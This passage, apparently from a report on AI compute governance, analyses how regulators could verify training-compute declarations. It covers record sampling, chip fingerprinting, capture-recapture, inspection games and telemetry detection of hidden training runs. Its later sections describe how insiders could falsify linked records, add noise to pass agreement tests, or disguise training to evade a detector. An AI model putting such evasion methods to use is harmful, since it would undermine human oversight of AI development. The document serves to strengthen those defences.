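| Jobs checked | Random error | Systematic error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
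| 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Checking all 60 jobs instead of 20 reduces the random error by over 40%, but the combined error by only about 14%. Even if the verifier measured every job a thousand times with the same meters, the combined error would still be about 5 million chip-hours. If the verifier raises an alarm only when D exceeds two standard deviations, it will usually miss differences of less than 10 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU.

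Large clusters make this worse. If a cluster ran ten times as many similar jobs and the verifier checked them all, the random error would grow only about threefold, but the systematic error would grow tenfold, to 50 million chip-hours. Applying a wrong MFU to every job has the same effect. In the earlier example, more records from the same cluster wouldn't have resolved the choice between 40% and 50%.

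A verifier can reduce systematic error by calibrating its meters against a trusted reference, or by adding a method whose errors have a different cause. Averaging two equally accurate methods with unrelated biases would reduce the error from 5 million to about 3.5 million. A second set of meters with the same calibration fault wouldn't help.

D can also hide problems when differences cancel out. If one job is overstated by a million chip-hours and another is understated by the same amount, D could be zero. The verifier should therefore look at the individual differences as well.

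### The chance of finding a false record

If a few records contain large falsehoods, the verifier may only need to check one of them to know that something is wrong. The chance of this depends on how many records it checks. With *N* records, *d* of them false, and *n* checked at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (ways to choose *n* records from the *N* − *d* true ones ÷ ways to choose *n* records from all *N*)

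Suppose 3 of the 60 job records are false and the verifier checks 20 at random. The chance that it misses all three is (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58), or 29%, so it has a 71% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 90%, it would have to check 32 records, more than half the total. If only one record were false, the verifier would have a one-in-three chance of finding it by checking 20.

These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check succeeds only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the three false records falls from 71% to about 61%. The sample also has to be random, and the operator mustn't know in advance which records the verifier will choose.

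Sampling is more efficient with large files because the required sample size depends mainly on the share of records that are false. If 5% are false, as in this example, a verifier needs to check about 45 records for a 90% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the file has 6,000 records or 6 million.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the same reasoning to chips. It proposes that each chip save a fingerprint of part of the model held in its memory at random times. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain every fingerprint they found by documenting the training run it came from. Unlike sampling job records, this can detect an undeclared run that has no job record, because the run leaves fingerprints on the chips that carried it out.

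When the run uses a small share of the chips, the number of inspections needed during it is approximately:

inspections = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *share* × *r*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *share* is the fraction of the owner's chips that took part, and *r* is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint between inspections. If a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average and inspections are 30 days apart, *r* is about 95%.

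Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 60 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an owner with 100,000 chips, and about 770 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of the smaller size would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

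These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on chips having logging software that the owner can't secretly disable. Many chips already sold lack the security features this requires. The calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because fingerprints saved before a run crosses the threshold don't show a violation. The verifier also needs a complete list of the owner's chips.

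### Estimating the runs missing from both lists

If a verifier has two incomplete lists of training runs, it can use their overlap to estimate how many runs are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Dual system estimation of census undercount in the presence of matching error* (1994), the US Census Bureau has used a version since 1950 to estimate how many people the census missed.

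Sekar and Deming (1949, *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*) developed the version most relevant here. They compared registrars' lists of births and deaths around Singur, in India, with lists that investigators compiled by going house to house (Hazra, 2015, *Estimating Hidden Events*). Some events were on only one list, and the method estimated how many were on neither.

Suppose a regulator has a list of runs that developers reported and a list of large training runs from cloud providers' logs. Thirty runs appear on both lists, 10 only on the first, and 20 only on the second, so the regulator knows of 60 runs.

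Among the 40 runs on the first list, 30 are also on the second and 10 aren't, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the lists are independent, the same ratio should apply to runs that aren't on the first list. Twenty of those are on the second list, so about a third as many should be on neither:

runs on neither list = 10 × 20 ÷ 30 ≈ 6.7

The estimated total is 66.7 runs. With the formula in Hazra, the standard error is about 3.9 and the 95% interval is 59 to 74. Since the regulator knows of 60 runs, anywhere from zero to 14 could plausibly be missing from both lists. *Estimating the completeness of death registration* likewise warns that the uncertainty can be considerable when there are few deaths to count.

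*Level, causes, and risk factors of stillbirth*, a study in the Indian city of Chandigarh, used a correction for small numbers. The correction adds one to the size of each list and to the overlap before calculating the total, then subtracts one from the result. Here it lowers the estimate of missing runs only slightly, from 6.7 to 6.5, and doesn't remove the uncertainty.

The method depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for training runs:

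| Assumption | How training-run records might break it | Usual effect on the estimate of missing runs |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | One list was compiled partly from the other, a problem that insiders can make much worse | Too low |
| On at least one list, every run has the same chance of appearing | Very large runs are easier to notice, so both lists favor them | Too low |
| The lists cover the same runs and period | One list covers a calendar year and the other a financial year | Too high |
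| Neither list has false or duplicate entries | A provider logs one run as three jobs | Too high |
| The linking is perfect | The verifier misses true matches or links different runs | Missed matches: too high. False links: too low |

Sekar and Deming allowed for some dependence by grouping similar events, such as those from the same small area or age group, and estimating each group separately. Suppose the regulator splits its 60 known runs into large and small ones. Among the large runs, 25 are on both lists, 4 only on the first and 10 only on the second. For the small runs, the figures are 5, 6 and 10. The estimates are 1.6 missing large runs and 12 missing small ones, or 13.6 in total, about twice the original estimate. The grouped estimate is probably less biased, but the figure for small runs depends on only five matches.

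The Chandigarh researchers dealt with dependence in another way. Hospitals there report stillbirths to the civil registration system, so the researchers combined the hospital and registration records into one list and compared it with records kept by community midwives. A regulator could likewise combine a developer's reports with any list compiled from them, then compare the result with a separate source.

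Equal chances can be hard to arrange. Rumford's *Use of the Chandrasekar-Deming Technique in the Liberian Fertility Survey* describes a survey that began in 1969. Local registrars visited households every month, and supervisors visited every six months without seeing the registrars' records. In one area, both recorded 196 migrations, the registrars alone recorded 486, and the supervisors alone recorded 147. The formula gave an estimate of 365 migrations that both had missed.

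Rumford thought this figure might be true but wrote that it "could hardly be published". The registrars had a list of who lived in each household and only had to ask about the past month. The supervisors had no such list and had to ask about a longer period, and when a whole family had moved away they might find nobody to interview. Editors found another 149 migrations by comparing the household lists, so some events were missing from both records. Cloud logs and developers' reports may be just as unequal, because a provider logs jobs automatically while a developer has to decide what to report.

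Even a good estimate would give only the number of missing runs, not which runs they were or how much compute they used. Seven missing runs could all be small experiments, or they could include one that crossed a legal threshold. The estimate also leaves out runs that could not have appeared on either list, such as those in a hidden data center that belongs to no reporting developer or cloud provider.

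### How missed matches inflate the estimate

The estimate is very sensitive to mistakes in linking the two lists. Suppose the verifier misses 3 of the 30 true matches, perhaps because a developer and a provider used different names and dates. Each of those runs then looks like two separate runs, one on each list. The verifier sees 27 matches, 13 runs only on the first list and 23 only on the second:

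runs on neither list = 13 × 23 ÷ 27 ≈ 11.1

Missing 10% of the matches raised the estimate from 6.7 to 11.1, an increase of about two-thirds. Three false links would lower the estimate to about 3.6 if they brought the number of matches to 33.

When lists are more complete, missed matches distort the estimate of missing events even more in relative terms, because fewer events are really missing. *Completeness and reliability of mortality data in Viet Nam* compared two registers with 1,335 and 1,231 deaths. It matched 1,099 deaths and estimated that 28 were on neither register. Missing a tenth of those matches would have tripled that estimate to about 85. But the estimated total would have risen by only about 11%, from 1,495 to 1,661, so missed matches matter less to someone who only wants the total.

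*Two improvements of the method for population size estimation* says the assumption of perfect linkage is "hardly ever met" in practice. A verifier that knows how often its linking fails can correct for this. In the example, the verifier might find only 27 matches. If it knew that it normally finds 90% of true matches and makes no false links, it could divide 27 by 0.9 to recover the true figure of 30.

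However, the correction depends on the 90% figure being accurate. If the verifier thought it found 80% of true matches, it would calculate about 34 matches and 3 missing runs, and if it thought it found them all, it would calculate 11.1 missing runs. A few dozen matches are too few to establish the rate precisely enough to choose confidently between these results.

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) proposes a simple correction for linkage errors that also makes the added uncertainty easy to calculate. That calculation can help a verifier decide how many records to rematch more carefully to measure its matching error rate. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) instead estimates linkage accuracy by modeling how many links each record has, so nobody has to review pairs by hand.

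*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) estimates the population size from the two lists without deciding which records match. The method still needs the assumptions of the Fellegi-Sunter model, including field independence, which training-run records may well violate.

With so few runs, a regulator would probably do better to investigate the unmatched entries directly. The example with three missed matches has only 36 unmatched entries, so the regulator could ask the developer or provider about each one. Similarly, the Liberian survey sent someone back to the household when the two records disagreed and the office couldn't resolve the difference from the forms.

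## How insider tampering breaks the independence assumptions

Asking about unmatched entries works when errors are accidental, because an accident rarely removes the same run from two companies' records. An insider can remove the run from both, leaving no unmatched entry to ask about. Insiders can also make false entries match or invent runs. Several of these changes make the records look better than unaltered records would.

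### What each kind of alteration does

In the earlier example, the regulator had one list of runs from developers' reports and another from cloud providers' logs. Thirty runs were on both lists, 10 were only on the first, and 20 were only on the second, which gave an estimate of 6.7 runs on neither. The table shows what happens if an insider alters the records of three runs that were on both lists, or adds three false runs.

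| Alteration | Linkage weights | Compute totals | Estimate of runs on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record changed so that the pair no longer matches | Fall | The two records give different totals | Rises to 11.1, although no more runs are missing |
| Run removed from both records | No pair left to weigh | Both fall together | Rises to 7.4, while the true figure rises to 9.7 |
| Both records changed to agree | Stay high | Both wrong by a similar amount | Stays at 6.7 |
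| Run invented in both records | High for a run that never happened | Both too high | Falls to 6.1 |
| Shared upstream log changed | Stay high, or no pair left | Every record that draws on the log is wrong in the same way | Same as removing, changing or inventing the run in both |

An alteration is easiest to notice when it changes only one record. In the linkage example, the report and the log entry agreed on all four fields and had a weight of about 12. If an insider changed the log's chip-hours enough to make that field disagree, the weight would fall to 4.6 and the rule would send the pair to a person. If the start date disagreed too, the weight would fall to about −3.9, so the rule would reject the pair and one run would look like two. But a change that kept the two chip-hour figures within 10% of each other wouldn't lower the weight.

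A verifier can't treat every mismatch as tampering. Binette and Steorts describe a Georgia law that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error or an outdated entry could put a registration on hold. They write that this led to about 670,000 cancellations in 2017.

When an insider removes three runs from both lists, the regulator knows of 57 runs instead of 60. Its estimate of the total falls from 66.7 to 64.4, although the true total hasn't changed. The smaller overlap makes the lists look slightly less complete, which raises the estimated number of unlisted runs, but only by enough to offset about a quarter of the runs removed.

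Changing both records to agree affects the statistics even less. Suppose an insider halves the chip-hours of the 16,000-chip run in both the report and the log. The two figures still differ by less than 5%, so the weight stays at about 12, while the run's apparent compute falls from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Capture-recapture counts runs regardless of size, so its estimate doesn't change. Compute accounting might reveal the 17 or 18 million missing chip-hours, but in the earlier cluster example, uncertainty about MFU alone could leave 33 million chip-hours unexplained.

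The effect of an invented run depends on which records contain it. Three false runs in the log alone would have no matching reports and would raise the estimate of missing runs to 7.7. Three false runs in both records would make the lists look more complete than they are. They would also add declared work, which could appear to account for chip-hours that an unreported run used.

The last kind of alteration needs access to only one system. Suppose the software that assigns jobs to chips keeps a log, and the provider's billing records, the provider's report to the regulator and the developer's compute report all draw on it. If someone changes the log before its data is copied, the verifier receives three matching records from two companies. Everyone who handled the later records may be honest, in which case interviewing them or auditing their work would reveal nothing.

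### How one insider can defeat three records

Suppose three records each miss a given run with probability 0.1. If source independence holds, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that an insider removes the run from two of the records together. In that case only the third record matters, and it misses the run with probability 0.1:

chance that all three miss the run = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

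This is six times the original figure. Part of the increase occurs because the two records each miss 14.5% of runs instead of 10%. But independent records with those higher rates would all miss a run with probability 0.002, so most of the increase comes from the dependence. If the insider could remove the run from all three records, perhaps by changing a shared log, the probability that all three miss it would be 0.051.

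A fourth record that also misses one run in ten would cut the probability that every record misses a run from 0.006 to 0.0006, if the insider can't change that record. If the insider can remove the run from it too, the probability falls only to 0.005. The number of records therefore matters much less than how many of them one person can change.

The 5% is an average over all runs, but insiders don't choose which runs to hide at random. If a company wants to hide a particular run and has someone who can remove it from two of the three records, the chance that all three miss it is 10%.

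### Why two lists can't show their own dependence

Statisticians often measure the dependence between two lists with an odds ratio, here called *k*. It is the odds that a run on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that a run missing from the first list is on the second. The first of these odds is 3 to 1, as before. If the lists are independent, *k* is 1. If *k* is above 1, a run missing from one list is more likely to be missing from the other.

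Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give an expression for the odds ratio that leads directly to the number of unseen runs:

runs on neither list = *k* × (runs only on the first × runs only on the second ÷ runs on both)

The part in brackets is the independent estimate of 6.7, so at *k* = 5 there would be 33 runs on neither list. The table shows the results for different values of *k*.

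| *k* | Runs on neither list | Total runs | Share on the first list | Share on the second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 13.3 | 73.3 | 55% | 68% |
| 5 | 33.3 | 93.3 | 43% | 54% |

Every row fits the observed counts of 30, 10 and 20. The verifier has three numbers but four unknowns: the total, the share of runs on each of the two lists, and *k*. Longer lists wouldn't help, because they would still give only three numbers.

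*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that this problem affects capture-recapture in general. Models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well yet give arbitrarily different totals. The paper argues that researchers who can't justify an assumption from what they know about the data shouldn't produce an estimate.

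Each run that an insider removes from both lists raises *k* without changing the runs that remain visible. If the lists are otherwise independent, one hidden run on top of the expected 6.7 gives a *k* of 1.15, and about 27 hidden runs would raise *k* to 5. One hidden run may be all that matters under a legal threshold, but it is much smaller than the estimate's ordinary margin of error, which spanned 59 to 74 total runs.

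### What a third list adds

A third list can reveal dependence between the first two. Suppose the verifier compiles one from electricity data, and the known runs divide up like this:

| | On both of the first two lists | Only on the first | Only on the second | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the third list | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Not on the third list | 15 | 5 | 10 | Unknown |

The verifier can now calculate *k* for the runs on the third list, because all four counts are visible. It is 15 × 10 ÷ (5 × 10), or 3. If *k* is also 3 for the other runs, then 3 × 5 × 10 ÷ 15, or 10 runs, are on no list. The estimated total is 80, compared with 66.7 from the first two lists alone.

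This calculation assumes that *k* is the same for runs on the third list and runs that aren't on it. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues explain that the standard three-list method relies on this assumption and that data from the three lists cannot test it. An insider who can change the third list makes it false. Suppose the true total is 80 and the insider removes eight of the ten runs that were only on the third list. The calculated *k* falls to 0.6, and the estimated number of runs on no list falls to 2, although the true number is 18. The estimated total is then 64, further from the true total than the two-list estimate.

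Adding more lists makes the assumption harder to judge. With four lists, the standard method assumes that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and few people could say whether that is plausible. Another option is to assume that one particular pair of lists is independent. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes this only among cases with the same measured characteristics. For example, two lists that mainly cover different regions could be independent within each region but not overall.

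A verifier could choose two records that no single insider can change, such as a utility's meter readings and a cloud provider's log. This seems the best available assumption, because the verifier can at least investigate who has access to each record. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes the usual approach as measuring every feature that affects whether a case appears on the lists. That probably won't be enough when someone may have tampered with the records, because the most important feature is then whether someone wanted to hide the run, which the verifier can't measure.

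Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much the choice of independence assumption can matter, using four lists with a total of 4,400 civilians killed in the 1999 Kosovo war. When they assumed that two of the lists, both based on refugee interviews, were independent, they estimated 9,691 deaths. The standard four-list assumption gave 16,941, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer the first estimate because the two organizations interviewed people in similar places, and neither tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. But one organization chose where to work partly based on reports of abuses, so some dependence is likely. A *k* of only about 1.4 between those two lists would raise their preferred estimate to 12,942.

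### When records agree too closely

Honest records usually differ a little, so very close agreement can be a warning sign. Suppose earlier audits show that honest reports and logs of the same run differ with a standard deviation of 5%, and that neither tends to be higher. Twelve new pairs that typically differ by only 1% would then agree more closely than honest records usually do.

To test whether this could be luck, the verifier divides each difference by 5%, squares the result and adds up the twelve squares. Honest pairs would give a sum of about 12 on average, while these give 12 × (1 ÷ 5)², or 0.48. If the honest differences are independent and follow a normal distribution, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, and the chance of a sum of 0.48 or less is about 2 in 10 million.

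That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true standard deviation for honest records were 2%, the chance would be about 1 in 220. It would be about 1 in 100 if the twelve pairs fell into three groups of four and every pair in a group had the same error. A verifier would need good data on how much honest records differ before using this test against anyone.

Close agreement can also have an innocent cause. If a developer filled in its report by copying the chip-hours from the provider's invoice, the report and the log would agree almost exactly, but the log would no longer be an independent check. The test is most useful for finding records that share a source, so a low result should lead the verifier to ask where each figure came from.

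A careful falsifier can defeat the test by adding noise. If the false figures differ from each other by as much as honest ones normally do, the sum of squares has the same distribution as for honest records, so collecting more pairs won't help. An insider who works with the records every day probably knows the normal spread at least as well as the verifier. With twelve pairs, typical differences anywhere from 3% to 7% would look ordinary.

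A record that the insider can't change may still expose the false figures. For example, if an insider halves the chip-hours in both the report and the log, then adds plausible noise, both figures will be about half the number estimated from power readings.

### A test on deliberately altered data

No published study seems to have tested record linkage on falsified compute records. The closest evidence comes from privacy research. *CVPL* (Khvatov and Neyman, 2026) simulated 10,000 marketing records with fields such as age, region, advertising channel and time of purchase, altered copies in ways meant to protect privacy, and tried to link them to the originals. The Fellegi-Sunter method linked 93% of the records on average, but with a precision of only 12–13%, meaning that the best-scoring candidate was rarely the true match.

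Those averages cover 13 versions of the data and exaggerate the problem. Seven were synthetic data, where precision was zero. A synthetic record doesn't necessarily correspond to any one original, so there may have been no true match. The three versions with random noise and swapped categories are closer to tampering. On those three, Khvatov and Neyman also tried their own method, which evaluates the fields together instead of adding up separate weights.

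| Amount of noise | Fellegi-Sunter: linked | Fellegi-Sunter: precision | New method: linked | New method: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.8% | 46% | 80% | 95% |
| Medium | 99.7% | 27% | 59% | 86% |
| High | 99.7% | 14% | 36% | 68% |

As the noise increased, Fellegi-Sunter still linked almost every record, but its precision fell by more than two-thirds. A verifier who monitored only the share of reports with a match would have had no warning. Khvatov and Neyman attribute the false links to fields that remain correlated after the alteration, which the standard method wrongly treats as independent evidence. Their own method did much better, although they tested it on data they had simulated.

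The percentages are weak evidence about compute reports. Each record's match had to be found among others with the same age band, region and gender, typically more than a thousand of them, while the verifier in the earlier example compared each report with 60 log entries. A bigger difference is that privacy noise is random, so it isn't aimed at a particular run and doesn't make false entries agree. An insider could falsify the one pair of records that matters while barely changing the average precision.

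### Setting limits on the dependence

A verifier can choose a range for *k* instead of assuming that it is 1. Sun and colleagues developed a way to turn such a range into an interval for the total, and used it to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. In the training-run example, a *k* between 1 and 5 gives 6.7 to 33 runs on neither list. A rough allowance for chance widens this to about 3 to 77. If the verifier can set limits for several pairs of lists, the true total must satisfy all of them, which may narrow the interval.

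An interval that wide reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate, but its upper limit needs a justification. A verifier who caps *k* at 5 is assuming that an insider removed no more than about 27 runs from both lists. That assumes part of the answer, since the verifier is trying to find out how many runs were hidden.

Physical evidence can provide a better limit. Suppose compute accounting shows that the known chips had time for at most 10 more runs of the size on the lists. Then no more than 10 such runs can be missing, and *k* can't be above 1.5. This limit doesn't cover chips that the verifier doesn't know about, and it depends on the accuracy of the meter readings.

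### Allowing for a share of altered records

A linkage model can account for possible tampering. In the earlier example, a true match has a 0.5% chance of disagreeing on both chip-hours and start date. If the verifier allows for a 5% chance that an insider changed both fields in one of the records, the chance that both disagree rises to 5.5%. A pair that disagrees on those fields but agrees on region and chip type then has a weight of −0.4 instead of −3.9, just below the threshold for human review.

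Lowering the threshold to include these pairs would also let in many false matches. Among the 2,400 pairs, about 171 non-matches would have the same pattern of agreement, compared with one or two altered matches. The verifier would need other evidence to identify the altered matches.

This kind of linkage model helps only when tampering makes records disagree. If an insider changes both records so that they agree, they still describe the same run, so the high linkage weight is correct. But the chip-hours are false, and the model doesn't test those.

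Capture-recapture models can also allow for two hidden groups of runs, such as honest and tampered-with runs, each with its own chances of appearing on each list. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that such a model needs at least twice as many lists as groups to determine the total number of runs. With two groups, a verifier would therefore need at least four lists, and those lists would have to be independent within each group. Even then, the model would have no data about runs that an insider removed from every list.

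### Tracing where each record came from

A verifier can find out which system first produced each record, which other records draw on it, and who could have changed it. Records that draw on the same log then count as one source. For example, if a billing log, a telemetry summary and a provider's report all copy one job log, a run missing from that log will be missing from all three.

The verifier should also keep the original records after linking them. Binette and Steorts say record linkage usually ends by merging matched records into one representative record. That is convenient for a census, but here it would discard the evidence of which company supplied which figure.

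Knowing who can change each record also shows how many people a falsifier would need. If falsifying five separate records took five accomplices, and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 41%. If one person could falsify all five by altering a shared upstream log, the chance is 10%. However, the same threats or loyalties might keep all five accomplices quiet, so their decisions may not be independent and 41% may be too high.

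Tracing relies on access logs and other documents that an insider might also be able to change. Cryptographic commitments can expose later changes, but they can't show that the first entry was true.

### Checks that an insider can't predict

In the earlier sampling example, a verifier who checked 20 of 60 job records at random had a 71% chance of finding at least one of three false ones. If an insider knows which 20 the verifier will check, they can put all three false records among the other 40, and the chance falls to zero. The chance is also zero if the verifier checks all 60 records but compares them only with a log that an insider has changed to match.

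The verifier should therefore also choose unpredictably which outside records to compare with a report. Suppose a report is false, and an insider has changed two of four outside records to agree with it. Comparing the report with one outside record chosen at random has a 50% chance of exposing it, and comparing it with two raises this to 83%. If the verifier always uses the same two records and the insider knows which they are, the insider can change those two, and the chance is zero.

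Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting randomly chosen monitoring equipment for signs of tampering and re-running randomly chosen segments of declared work. Re-running doesn't rely on a usage log, but they warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, so the verifier would need further tests.

They also point out that a violator needs to get past only one part of the system and will choose the weakest. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false report, a 90% chance of catching undeclared work in a known cluster, and a 30% chance of finding a hidden data center. A developer free to choose among the three would use a hidden data center and face a 30% chance of detection. Raising either of the other figures to 99% wouldn't change that.

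### When the falsifier responds to the test

Sampling formulas treat false records as randomly scattered, but a falsifier can adapt to the verifier's methods. Inspection games model this situation mathematically. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty are known for applying these games to nuclear safeguards, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) lists arms control, auditing and tax inspection among the games' uses.

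*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes the simplest version, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. Suppose a hidden run is worth 10 to a developer if nobody detects it, and costs the developer 40 if someone does. An inspection costs the verifier 1 and always detects a violation, while an undetected violation costs the verifier 20. If the verifier inspects with probability *p*, the developer's expected gain from a violation is:

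10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p*

This is zero when *p* is 20%. The developer would violate every time if the verifier never inspected, and the verifier would stop inspecting to save the cost if the developer never violated. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The verifier inspects 20% of the time, and the developer violates 5% of the time, which is just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost.

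The verifier can do better by announcing its inspection rate. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, the developer does best by complying, and the verifier's expected loss falls from 1 to about 0.2. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes earlier work showing that this kind of commitment benefits the inspector. The commitment has to be credible, because a verifier that expects compliance will be tempted to skip inspections. The verifier should publish only the rate and keep secret which records it will check.

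The timing of inspections also matters. In a game by Melvin Dresher, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other player can count them as they happen. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and a violator gains 1 if undetected and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always inspects in the first period, the other player can safely violate in the second. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise save the inspection for the second.

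*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's game and finds that the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how much each violation is worth to the violator. That would be useful for a regulator, which is unlikely to know what a hidden training run is worth. But in Dresher's game, an inspector can detect a violation only while it is happening. This suits checks on chips in use better than checks on records, which a verifier can examine months later if nobody has altered them.

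Inspections that sometimes miss violations must happen more often to deter them. In the first game, if an inspection detected only half of all violations, the verifier would have to inspect 40% of the time to deter the developer. If it detected fewer than one in five, even constant inspection wouldn't be enough. If an insider has changed a log to match a false report, comparing the two detects nothing, so comparing them more often doesn't deter the developer.

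## Laboratory tests of chip and power measurements

A verifier that can trust neither the report nor the log needs a record from another source. The chips' own readings, called telemetry, could show whether the chips were training a model, provided nobody has altered those readings too.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this with 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centers. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine readings from each chip: how busy its processor and memory were, how much memory it was using, its power draw, its temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer. These readings don't reveal the AI model's parameters, training data or code, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

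The collection contains 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as other kinds of work and improved both the disguises and the detector over five rounds.

### How well the detector recognized training

The detector is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each classify a 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. The software first converts the readings into 166 figures, such as average power and how regularly power rises and falls. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the stretch comes from training, and the user decides how high that probability must be to raise an alarm.

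Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this difference. But a verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed, so energy use alone can't distinguish training from inference on three times as many tokens. In the study's data, 101 of 286 non-training setups on one type of H100 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so the detector also needs to track how the readings change over time.

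The detector was right 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't been trained on. It recognized 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work (its false positive rate). These figures cover the whole collection, including the disguised runs, but the detector had usually been trained on other runs of the same workload. For a harder test, the researchers grouped the disguises into 20 families and left each family out of the training data in turn.

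| What the detector had to classify | Correct |
|---|---|
| New runs from the whole collection | 98.2% |
| Ordinary workloads it hadn't trained on (earliest version of the detector) | 97.6% |
| Disguises of an unseen family, average of 18 families | 95.2% |
| The same, including two families designed with access to the detector | 92.2% |
| The hardest family designed without that access | 59.1% |
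| The hardest family designed with it | 42.6% |

Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families. The average of 95.2% counts every family equally, but a developer trying to evade detection would choose the disguise that worked best, so the last two rows are more relevant to deliberate evasion. The detector did better on the four families in which disguised training used several chips, catching at least 99.6% in each. Large training runs always use many chips, so this is probably the most encouraging result for a regulator.

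The error rates seem to apply to 30-second stretches rather than whole jobs, which could make long runs easier to catch. If the detector flagged 42.6% of a job's stretches, compared with about 3% for ordinary work, the job would stand out within minutes. However, the 42.6% is an average over three versions of one disguise, and one of them may have triggered very few alarms, in which case watching it for longer wouldn't help much.

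The detector also worked on unfamiliar chips, correctly classifying at least 99.4% of readings from a ninth chip model after training on the other eight. Those eight had probably run many of the same workloads, so this mainly tests the detector on new hardware rather than new workloads. When it was trained on only one consumer chip, its accuracy on data center chips was often below 50%. A verifier would therefore need sample readings from a wide range of hardware.

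### How many alarms would be right

An accuracy of 98.2% doesn't mean that 98.2% of alarms would be right. Suppose a verifier screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training and the rest aren't training at all. If the study's error rates held for whole jobs, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, which is 303 false alarms:

share of alarms that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

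About one alarm in four would be correct. The study's own figure is 97.4%, but well over half of its runs were training, which left much less other work to cause false alarms. This share depends heavily on how common undeclared training is.

| Undeclared training jobs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
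| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

A verifier could raise the probability threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training. If 1% of jobs are undeclared training, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1%, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be correct.

A second check could help more. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 true alarms and only nine of the 303 false ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be right. It would help much less if both checks made the same mistakes.

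The verifier could also ignore small jobs. In the earlier linkage example, only 60 log entries exceeded a million chip-hours. Even if none of them were training, the detector would raise about two false alarms, which a regulator could investigate by hand.

False positives can also inflate a verifier's estimate of how many chip-hours went to training. In the compute-accounting example, a cluster's chips were active for 167 million chip-hours. If all of that was inference, a 3.06% false positive rate would label about 5 million chip-hours as training, enough for a run of 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% MFU. The detector doesn't measure FLOP, so the verifier would still be uncertain about MFU.

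### The operator must not be able to alter the readings

All these results depend on the chip's operator being unable to change the readings. The disguises in the study changed what the chips did, but the readings were still accurate. If an operator could replace the readings, the operator would control the detector's input.

The condition is easiest to meet when a developer rents chips from an unrelated cloud company. The developer controls its own software but not the host system or the hardware, so the cloud company can collect readings that the developer can't edit. Seferis and Fist's proposal for adding up training runs split across providers needs this kind of classification at every provider. Like usage logs, the readings aren't an independent record when the developer owns the chips.

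Rahman and Tajdari list what a verifier would need in that case. It would have to read the values from a source the operator can't tamper with. The hardware would have to sign those values so nobody could substitute other readings or replay old ones on the way to the verifier. The verifier would also need proof that the operator hadn't replaced the detector with a more lenient version.

Current chips don't offer this protection. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed usage log, and that someone with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The researchers who built the detector don't dispute this, and describe secure hardware as the next problem to solve.

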